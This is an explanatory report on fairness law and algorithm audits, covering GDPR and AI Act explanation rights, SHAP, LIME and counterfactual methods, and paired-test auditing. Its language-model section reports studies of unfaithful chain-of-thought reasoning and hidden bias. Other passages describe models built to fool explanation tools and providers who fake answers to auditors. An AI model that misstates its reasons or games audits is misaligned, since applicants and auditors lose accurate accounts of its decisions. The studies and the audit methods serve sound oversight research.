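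Much of the underlying law remains. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, and workers can still bring disparate impact claims, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. State and local agencies can bring them too, according to Hinshaw's *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*. Illinois, for example, amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The opinion also does not change age discrimination law, which is part of the basis for *Mobley v. Workday*, a private lawsuit over hiring software. In lending, courts have consistently found that the credit statute itself prohibits disparate impact, according to Black, Bogen and colleagues.

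The change matters most for welfare agencies and others that depend on federal funds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals could not sue to enforce the disparate impact rules under Title VI. Only the federal government could enforce them, so when a department deletes its rule, claimants cannot bring their own disparate impact claims under Title VI instead.

The administration mainly argues that employers who fear a disparate-impact lawsuit may quietly hire by quota, because nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another and validation studies are expensive. The Supreme Court warned of this in 1989 and 2015. The Office of Legal Counsel would therefore keep disparate impact only as a way to expose likely intentional discrimination. This would still cover an employer that adopted a pointless requirement to keep women out.

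It would rarely catch the career-gap rule, which nobody chose and which may predict performance well enough to look rational. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports a related objection from EEOC commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who pointed to the growing use of hiring tools that can contain "inherent biases". The concern about quotas is a good reason to require proof of causation and to accept serious business reasons, but a weaker reason to stop looking at effects, since an employer can often reduce a disparity by choosing an equally accurate model and applying it to everyone.

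Private lawsuits are unlikely to replace federal enforcement. The lenders whom Black, Bogen and colleagues studied worried more about regulators' routine examinations than about lawsuits, and examiners could ask for a bank's tests before any customer complained. A participant at one regulated lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

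## Checking whether a system's decisions can be explained

An explainability review checks whether the people who need an explanation of a system's decisions can get one that is accurate and usable. A woman rejected for a job because the software lowered her score for a career gap may never learn that it did so. Equality law is of little use to her until she knows roughly why she ranked low.

People need different explanations of a system's decisions depending on their role. Suppose a bank uses software to predict the chance that each applicant will default on a loan. A rejected applicant needs reasons specific enough to dispute ("I repaid that debt in March") or act on. A loan officer who may override the prediction needs to know which information the software used and which it left out. A regulator needs evidence of how the software behaves across thousands of applicants, which usually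 means documents, test results and access to the model. Source code might be enough for the regulator but would be useless to the applicant, so a reviewer should first write down who will receive each explanation and what they should be able to do with it.

### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least offer human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

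The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) closed much of the loophole that the word "solely" seemed to give companies, whose employees usually make the final decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked what information the agency held on her, it gave her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

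If the Court had accepted the argument that SCHUFA made no decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the loan applicant an explanation, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and whether one of the exceptions applied.

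The ruling would help some of the housing office's tenants. Under the original plan, a high score in effect stopped the rent money, so a tenant could argue that the score was the decision. That argument is much weaker under the revised plan, where the score only sets the order of the files.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her showed very good credit standing. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed her own data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought Dun & Bradstreet would also have to supply a list of scores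 covering the six months before and after her own, so that she could verify this information.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

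The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible but wrong explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave equal weight to certain data about her. The Court held that if the real assessment worked differently, the company had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

Trade secrecy no longer justifies a general refusal to explain a decision either. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice found it incompatible with the GDPR. The procedure is fair to both sides but can be very slow. An Austrian court had already decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed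 this customer more information. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

The Commission has proposed that Article 22 should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a first compromise draft among the member states left this change out.

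### When the AI Act's right to an explanation begins

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output, so a claimant does not have to show that the human reviewer had no real say in the decision. Under *Article 86*, the European Commission's consolidated version of the text, an affected person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the listed high-risk uses except critical infrastructure.

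Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so anyone who already has that right under the GDPR has to rely on the GDPR. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. But if a manager at the supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with software gives real thought to every application, Article 86 may be a rejected applicant's only right to an explanation.

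It is uncertain whether she can use Article 86 yet. The amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set most of the duties attached to that classification. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives. Going by the wording, it already applies.

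The right to an explanation depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that none of these systems is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed the sections for which technical standards and authorities were not ready, and that a bank can explain a refusal without either. The applicant's reading fits the dates better, but the amending regulation does not settle the question, and a court may have to.

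If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules take effect, the amended Act applies to its operators only if the system's design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Read literally, the exemption for unchanged systems extends to Article 86, so a bank that left its existing credit model unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under the Act.

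A deployer also needs information from the provider to explain a system's decisions. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its technical means of helping to explain an output. A provider whose system has no such means could omit that entry but would still have the general duty of transparency. Article 13 starts to apply to the listed uses on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*. If Article 86 already applies, there are sixteen months in which deployers must explain decisions but providers do not yet have to supply the information needed. A bank buying software in that period should write the provider's duty to supply it into the contract.

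### Explaining one refusal in several ways

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 0.4, and an applicant's is 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the software uses only two features. The applicant owes 18,000 euros and has been in her job for six months. The analysts compare her with a reference applicant who owes 6,000 euros and has been employed for five years, and they run the software on all four combinations:

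| Debts | Time in job | Whose values | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 | 5 years | Neither feature hers | v(none) = 0.2 |
| €18,000 | 5 years | Debts hers | v(1) = 0.5 |
| €6,000 | 6 months | Time in job hers | v(2) = 0.3 |
| €18,000 | 6 months | Both hers | v(both) = 0.8 |

Her risk is 0.6 higher than the reference applicant's. Shapley values divide that difference between the features. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out what a group of players earns together, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built them into a widely used method called SHAP. The analyst switches the features from the reference values to the applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages what each one adds:

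*Debts: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.3)] = ½ × (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.4*

*Time in job: ½ × [(0.3 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.5)] = ½ × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.2*

The contributions add up to 0.6, as they must. On their own, her debts would have added 0.3 and her short time in the job 0.1. The other 0.2 comes from having both at once, and the method splits it equally. With *n* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

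*φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]*

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other features. A model with 20 features has more than a million such combinations, so software usually estimates the result from a sample.

The answer depends on the reference applicant. If the bank compares her with someone who owes 6,000 euros but, like her, has been in a job for six months, the starting risk is 0.3, her debts contribute 0.5 and her time in the job contributes nothing. Both calculations are correct. A bank that wants to avoid discussing job tenure could choose the second comparison, so a reviewer should ask who chose the reference applicant and why.

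Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced another method, LIME, in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* The analyst makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the software on each, and fits a simple formula *g* to the predictions *f*, giving more weight *w* to the copies that most resemble her. The formula is the one that minimises

*Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²*

subject to a limit on its complexity. In a toy version with only the four combinations above, equal weights give a starting value of 0.15, plus 0.4 for her debts and 0.2 for her time in the job. If the analyst gives no weight to the reference applicant, who differs from her in both respects, the starting value is 0 and the contributions are 0.5 and 0.3. How near a copy has to be before it counts is the analyst's choice, and for real data there is often no obviously right answer.

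Neither method tells the applicant what to do. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed looking for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. With debts of 6,000 euros, her risk would have been 0.3 and the bank would have lent her the money. With five years in the job and the same debts, it would have been 0.5, still too high. The analysts then try amounts in between, and find that the risk first drops below 0.4 when the debts are 8,000 euros. The bank can now write to her:

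> We would have approved your application if your debts had been 8,000 euros or less. Our records show 18,000 euros. Five years in your present job would not have been enough by itself.

The applicant can check the figure of 18,000, and if it is right, she knows how much to repay. This comes close to what the Court suggested in Dun & Bradstreet, and the bank has not disclosed its formula. But the letter describes a past decision, and the bank may change its model before she has repaid anything. There are usually many possible counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which to send. The sentence about debts could also be true even if the software penalised women.

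A bank could use a model that people can read, such as a scorecard with a few point values or a short list of rules. It would then need no separate explanations, because the calculation itself would explain each decision.

### Testing whether an explanation is accurate

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. To test it, a reviewer can use the explanation to predict the model's output for new cases, then run those cases through the model and compare the results. The LIME formula that left out the reference applicant fits the other three combinations perfectly, but it predicts a risk of 0 for the reference applicant, while the software predicts 0.2. To test a counterfactual, the reviewer makes the proposed change in the live system and checks whether the decision is reversed.

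A simplified model can have high overall fidelity and still reproduce refusals poorly. If a bank refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, a simplified model that correctly identifies 50 of the refusals and approves everyone else agrees with the bank's model 95% of the time, but it misses half of the refusals, which are the decisions people ask about. Reviewers should therefore report fidelity separately for refusals and for each group large enough to test.

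A cruder check is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classification. They replaced the trained model's internal values with random ones. Some methods still produced much the same highlights, so those highlights could not have reflected what the model had learned.

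Deliberate deception is harder to detect. LIME and some versions of SHAP work by running the model on artificial cases, and a provider can train a model to recognise these cases. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this using data on criminal defendants, local crime rates and German loan applicants. Its models judged real cases by race or sex alone, but switched to an irrelevant feature whenever a case looked artificial. For the model that judged defendants, LIME ranked race first before this disguise was added and the irrelevant feature first afterwards. SHAP was harder to fool completely.

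This demonstration shows that a reviewer should not accept a provider's feature rankings as proof that a model ignores a protected characteristic, though it does not show that any lender has disguised a model in this way. Comparing selection and error rates between groups would still reveal a disparity, because the disguise does not change the model's decisions about real people. Even an accurate explanation can miss discrimination. If postcode stands in for ethnic origin, the ranking will list postcode, and someone has to know the city to see the problem.

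### Stability and agreement

To test stability, the reviewer adds 10 euros to the applicant's debts and asks for the explanation again, then repeats the original request with a new random sample. If the predicted risk jumps, the model is unstable, but if the risk hardly changes while the main reason switches from debts to time in the job, the explanation is unstable. An applicant who received both versions could reasonably conclude that the bank was making up its reasons. The bank should set a standard before the test, for instance that the two main reasons stay the same in at least 95 of 100 repetitions.

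Counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would reverse a decision, can hide unequal treatment of groups. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models on loan and crime data that seemed to offer different groups equally easy ways to reverse a decision. When people's data were changed slightly, some groups received counterfactuals that were up to 20 times easier to carry out. An auditor who looked only at the original records would have missed this disparity.

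A reviewer can also compare explanation methods by checking whether they name the same main features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that they often disagreed. Of the data scientists they interviewed, 84% said they ran into such conflicts in their daily work. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, most used rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

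Some of this disagreement is harmless, since two methods may measure different things, as they did for the loan applicant. The disagreement becomes a legal problem when an organisation must send a person one explanation and can pick the most convenient. The bank should choose its method and settings before use, record why, and apply them to everyone. Methods that agree may still be wrong, because a model trained to recognise artificial cases could cause several of them to give false explanations at once.

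### Whether people decide better with an explanation

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still not help the loan officer. Researchers can test directly whether it helps by showing some officers only the software's recommendation and others the explanation as well. The researchers must know which recommendations are wrong.

Suppose 160 of 200 recommendations are correct. Without explanations, officers accept 144 of the correct ones and reject 20 of the 40 wrong ones, so they decide 164 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 152 of the correct ones but reject only 12 of the wrong ones, so they again decide 164 correctly. Their overall accuracy is the same, but they accept 28 wrong recommendations instead of 20. A test that measured only accuracy, or only asked the officers whether they liked the explanations, would not detect this increase.

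*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Participants who saw a simple model and its workings were better at predicting what it would do. But they did not follow its good advice more closely, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. The participants were members of the public estimating apartment prices, so the results may not apply to credit decisions. Still, they had the kind of transparency that people often assume will make human oversight work.

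In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and to answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better with the system's help than people who saw only its confidence. A later meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), found that explanations had no significant effect.

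*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a likely reason. It argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check whether the advice is correct. A bar chart that gives debts a weight of 0.4 does not help a loan officer do that, but a note that the software counted a car loan of 10,000 euros does, because the officer can see on the bank statement that the applicant paid it off. For caseworkers, the bank should therefore put more effort into showing the facts behind a prediction than into ranking features. These studies provide less evidence about applicants, who know their own circumstances and have a strong reason to look for errors.

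### Rudin's case for models people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that most work on explaining complex models tries to solve a problem that organisations could avoid. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model for 90% of applicants, it misdescribes the decision for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them.

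Rudin also disputes that a readable model has to be less accurate. She finds that for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income and debts, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the data carefully. Her example comes from the dispute over COMPAS, where a short list of rules predicted rearrest in the Broward County data about as well as the commercial tool. The rules predicted an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. She attributes this partly to model multiplicity, which also makes less discriminatory alternatives likely. If many different models are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple.

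The bank's four test cases show how this might work. The LIME formula with equal weights could serve as a scorecard on its own. An applicant would start with 15 points, get 40 more for the higher debts and 20 more for the short time in the job, and be refused if the total was above 40. In all four cases, the score is within five points of the software's prediction and leads to the same decision. This is unsurprising with only two features, so the bank would need to repeat the comparison on thousands of real applications.

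There are several good objections to Rudin's argument. Her evidence is strongest for data in tables and much weaker for free text, where no known short list of rules performs as well as a large language model. Her group has built readable models for images, but these require more specialised work. Companies may also be unable to charge much for a short list of rules, a problem Rudin recognises.

Another reply is that being able to read a model does not mean understanding it. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood models for two public policy problems, for example by asking them to predict a model's output. Complex models with added explanations could be as easy to understand as supposedly interpretable ones, and more information sometimes confused people. The apartment experiment also supports this reply.

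This is a good argument against assuming that a scorecard will improve a loan officer's decisions. It weakens Rudin's point about the applicant less, because a lawyer or an advice charity can read the scorecard for her and be certain that it is what the bank used. A readable rule can still be unlawful, but being able to read it can make that easy to spot. Anyone who reads the rule list for defendants can see that it treats young men differently from young women.

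Rudin suggests that for some high-stakes decisions the law could forbid a complex model where a readable one performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require anyone introducing a complex model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The milder proposal seems right for lending and benefits. It would take little extra work, because the provider already has the data and the test results for comparison, and a bank that still preferred the complex model would have to explain what advantage that model offered.

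### When a language model gives the reasons

A large language model can write an explanation of its own decision. If a bank gives it a loan application and asks for a decision with reasons, it will produce a fluent paragraph about debts and job tenure. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Models generate both kinds of text in the same way as any other text. Nothing guarantees that the factors mentioned are the ones that determined the decision, even if the text looks like a record of how the model reached it.

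To test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers change something in the input and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

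Planted hints are an artificial test, and failures seem to be rarer without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one place is larger than another, then whether the second is larger than the first. Some models argued for "yes" both times and invented a different justification for each answer. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Contradictions are only one symptom of unfaithful explanations, though, and a model can be consistently influenced by something it never mentions.

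In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs along with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models could infer race and gender from clues such as the college a candidate had attended, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

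*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such hidden influences. The software suggests characteristics that might matter, varies them one at a time, and flags those that significantly change decisions but are not cited in the model's reasoning. Across six models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions, it found the familiar effects of sex, race and religion, and some that nobody had been looking for, such as the effect of writing formally.

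Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so the bank has to test its own system rather than rely on these percentages. If the model's output gives the applicant's debts as the reason for refusal, analysts can halve the debts and rerun the application many times, since the same model may answer differently each time. Suppose 80 of 100 runs end in refusal with her real debts and 78 with half of them, but only 40 when analysts change the name of her university. The letter about her debts would then be seriously misleading, even if it sounded sensible.

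Such a letter would probably not satisfy the GDPR, since the Court requires an explanation of the method the company actually applied. A deployer can't meet its duty just by forwarding the model's generated explanation. The deployer could use the model only to extract facts from documents, such as the size of each debt, and make the decision by a written rule. The applicant could then correct the facts and read the rule. This is impractical for decisions that depend on judging a long piece of writing. In those cases, a person should decide for their own reasons before seeing the model's output.

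Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can reveal an improper reason that the bank might otherwise miss, such as a remark about the applicant's nationality. The absence of such a remark is much weaker evidence that nationality had no effect.

People, like language models, can misreport the reasons for their decisions. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why they chose it. When an official refuses a benefit, courts usually ask whether the stated reasons are lawful and supported by the facts, rather than investigating the official's psychology. A language model's reasons could pass the same test.

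Malgieri and Pasquale distinguish explanation from justification. A well-argued letter might justify refusing the loan even if it did not describe how the model reached its answer, and an applicant with very high debts may have no complaint about the outcome. But she would still lack the explanation she is owed under the GDPR, and the bank might still be favouring some universities over others in thousands of applications. The bank should test for this before it uses the model to write to applicants, by giving the model the same file 100 times with one detail changed. Nobody can do that with a human official, so an official's hidden preference is very hard to prove.

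## How an algorithm audit is carried out

In an algorithm audit, someone tests a system against stated criteria and writes a report that other people can check. Without such a report, when a bank tests its own model, everyone else has to take its word for the result. The auditor may or may not work for the bank, which affects what the auditor can see and how far anyone should trust the findings.

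### Who carries out the audit

An employer whose recruitment software deducts points for career breaks could have its own staff audit the software or hire a firm to do it. A regulator could also investigate, and researchers or journalists could test the software without the employer's consent.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of the provider or deployer | Potentially everything, including the engineers | Weak, because their employer owns or uses the system | Can stop a launch if managers have given them that authority |
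| A hired firm | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on who chooses and pays the firm | Can refuse to approve the system |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Usually strong, though less so when it investigates its own government | Can compel answers and impose penalties |
| Researchers or journalists | Public websites, public records, volunteers' data | Strong | Can publish what they find |

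Internal auditors can examine a system earlier than outsiders can. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out that outsiders tend to audit a system only after it has affected people, and often see only its outputs. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

Regulators have the strongest legal powers. European data protection authorities can enter premises and demand the information they need. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can require documents and data, and source code if those are not enough. But no regulator has the staff to examine more than a few of the systems in use.

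Uninvited investigators have found some of the best-known faults in algorithms. An outside audit cited by Raji and colleagues found that commercial facial analysis made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores without needing Northpointe's permission. Uninvited investigators can choose their own questions, but the provider doesn't have to answer them and may close the investigators' accounts.

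### From the first question to the follow-up

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an early framework for internal audits with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. In the scoping stage, auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm. They then identify who worked on the system, interview those people, and start a list of ways it could fail. Next they collect the documents that describe the data and the model, and sometimes have to write missing ones. They test the system and grade each possible failure by likelihood and severity. Finally, they compare the results with the standards set at the start and agree with the engineers on a repair plan.

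The outcome of an audit can vary, as two invented projects show. The first is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. An audit might lead the company to train the software on a wider range of faces and let customers choose whether to use the feature. The second is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. An audit might lead the company to cancel this project.

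The framework's main weakness is that, for lack of formal standards, it has auditors measure systems against the company's own AI principles. A company that has promised only "fairness" can decide later what it meant. Raji and colleagues also didn't specify how similar the results for different groups have to be. An auditor of the recruitment software should take the criteria from equality law and set numerical thresholds for them.

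An auditor checking hiring software would first write down exactly what the audit covers, for instance version 4.2 of the software, with one employer's settings, from applications for an office job to the recruiter's interview list. The auditor would then set the criteria before testing, because an auditor who chose the measure after seeing the results could usually find one that the software passed. The auditor might, for example, report a fault if women's selection rate falls below four-fifths of men's or if the gap is statistically significant.

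The auditor then obtains access and runs the tests, but the results still need interpretation. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe an error they made when they asked language models to rate job applications from 1 to 5. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the applications, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points relative to White applicants, but the two groups' names had appeared on different applications in that subset. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

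The audit report should identify the version tested, the access the auditor had and anything the provider refused to supply. The auditor also has to check that the provider corrects the faults. If the provider removes the career-break deduction, the auditor should retest the software on new applications, because a provider that knows the original test cases could adjust the software to pass only those.

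More recent frameworks give the auditor more control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written for companies with the most advanced models, recommends a standard process that lets auditors choose their methods, set their own criteria and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. The company can correct factual errors but should have no influence on the conclusions. For hiring, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) proposes auditing a model before use, starting with the vocabulary of the job advertisement. The auditor then tests the model, flags any result below the four-fifths threshold, and prepares the documentation for the AI Act.

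*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, found that over 66% of them were concepts or proposals rather than audits that had been carried out. More than half of the documents reviewed did not specify who the auditor was, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor.

### What each kind of access reveals

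*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each answer. White-box access lets the auditor examine everything inside the model and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data, source code and the results of the provider's own tests.

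Testing outputs can reveal faults that nobody designed or recorded. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five current language models to rank four candidates at a time, and found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect comparable to or larger than any effect of race or sex they measured in the rankings. An employer's documents would not mention this preference, and an auditor who inspected the model's internal values without running it would be unlikely to notice it.

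Access to a model's internals helps auditors detect a provider that fakes the model's answers. When the auditor submits one applicant's data, a dishonest provider could return the model's result for a different applicant. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated this with 1,500 small models. They trained detectors to spot the false answers and rated them on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they had. Adding the model's raw score improved the rating by 0.08, adding the internal layer nearest the output improved it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input improved it by another 0.05. Real systems are far larger. A determined provider might also fake the internals, though this is harder to do consistently.

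Auditors learn from documents and staff how people use the system. An employer's written policy may require recruiters to read every application, while in practice they never open the lower half of the list. The model's outputs and internals would be the same either way, so the auditor has to interview the recruiters or check which files they opened.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it gives concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice. Earlier that year, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a provider who knows the tests can change the answers to them without fixing the model.

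Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the most useful kind of access depends on what the auditor is measuring. They trained 1,650 small models and varied the resources an auditor had for estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor's own software was powerful enough. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor measuring selection rates should therefore usually ask for more queries before asking for the model's weights.

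Examining a model's internals can help the auditor find the cause of a gap in how it treats different groups. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates who belonged to alumni networks of historically Black colleges. This may not have been because of race, since a college's name also indicates prestige and region. Using an unrelated dataset, they located a pattern inside the models that separated Black from White candidates. When they neutralised this pattern, the gap shrank substantially, which suggests that the models had been reacting to race.

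Still, access to a model's internals does not guarantee a reliable test. Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With full access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

### The paired test

In a paired test, an auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name. If the decisions differ systematically, the signal must be the reason. The method came from research on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names.

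An auditor can test hiring software for discrimination by submitting the same CV under two different names in separate sessions. This is easier than testing an employer, who may become suspicious after receiving both versions.

A paired test that changes only the names on CVs will not find the career-break deduction, because the software deducts the same points from Emily as from Ryan. The auditor could test for the deduction by adding a two-year break to one of two identical CVs, but would first have to suspect that the deduction exists.

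Removing names from CVs does not always hide applicants' demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine models in which the text of anonymised CVs still revealed it. Names are also an imperfect signal of demographic identity. *AgentFairBench* notes that they indicate social class as well as race, and its own set of names does not cover age, disability or national origin.

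### How many applications the test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to be able to detect selection rates of 30% and 24%. Their ratio is exactly 0.80, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. The auditor uses the conventional 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a gap of this size four times in five. The number needed is approximately

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²*

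where *d* is the gap (0.06), 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. *V* is the variance, which measures how much chance affects each comparison. For two separate groups of applicants,

*V = 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.3924*

*n = 7.84 × 0.3924 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 855*

The auditor needs about 855 applications per group, or 1,710 in all.

Now suppose the auditor submits each application under a man's name and a woman's name, with these results:

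| | Woman's version selected | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Man's version selected** | 22% | 8% |
| **Man's version rejected** | 2% | 68% |

The selection rates are still 30% and 24%. But strong applications succeed under either name and weak ones fail under either, so the two versions get different decisions in only 10% of pairs. For paired data, *V* is the share of such pairs minus *d²*:

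*V = 0.10 − 0.0036 = 0.0964*

*n = 7.84 × 0.0964 ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 210*

About 210 pairs, or 420 applications, are enough. Pairing helps because it removes differences in quality between applicants, which would otherwise obscure the effect of the name. If the two decisions in each pair were unrelated, they would differ in 39.6% of pairs, and the auditor would again need 855 pairs.

To analyse the results, auditors often use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different decisions. Gao and colleagues submitted 24,024 pairs to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. The decisions differed in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. The model chose only the White candidate in 953 of these and only the Black candidate in 443. The test statistic is

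*(|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) ≈ 186*

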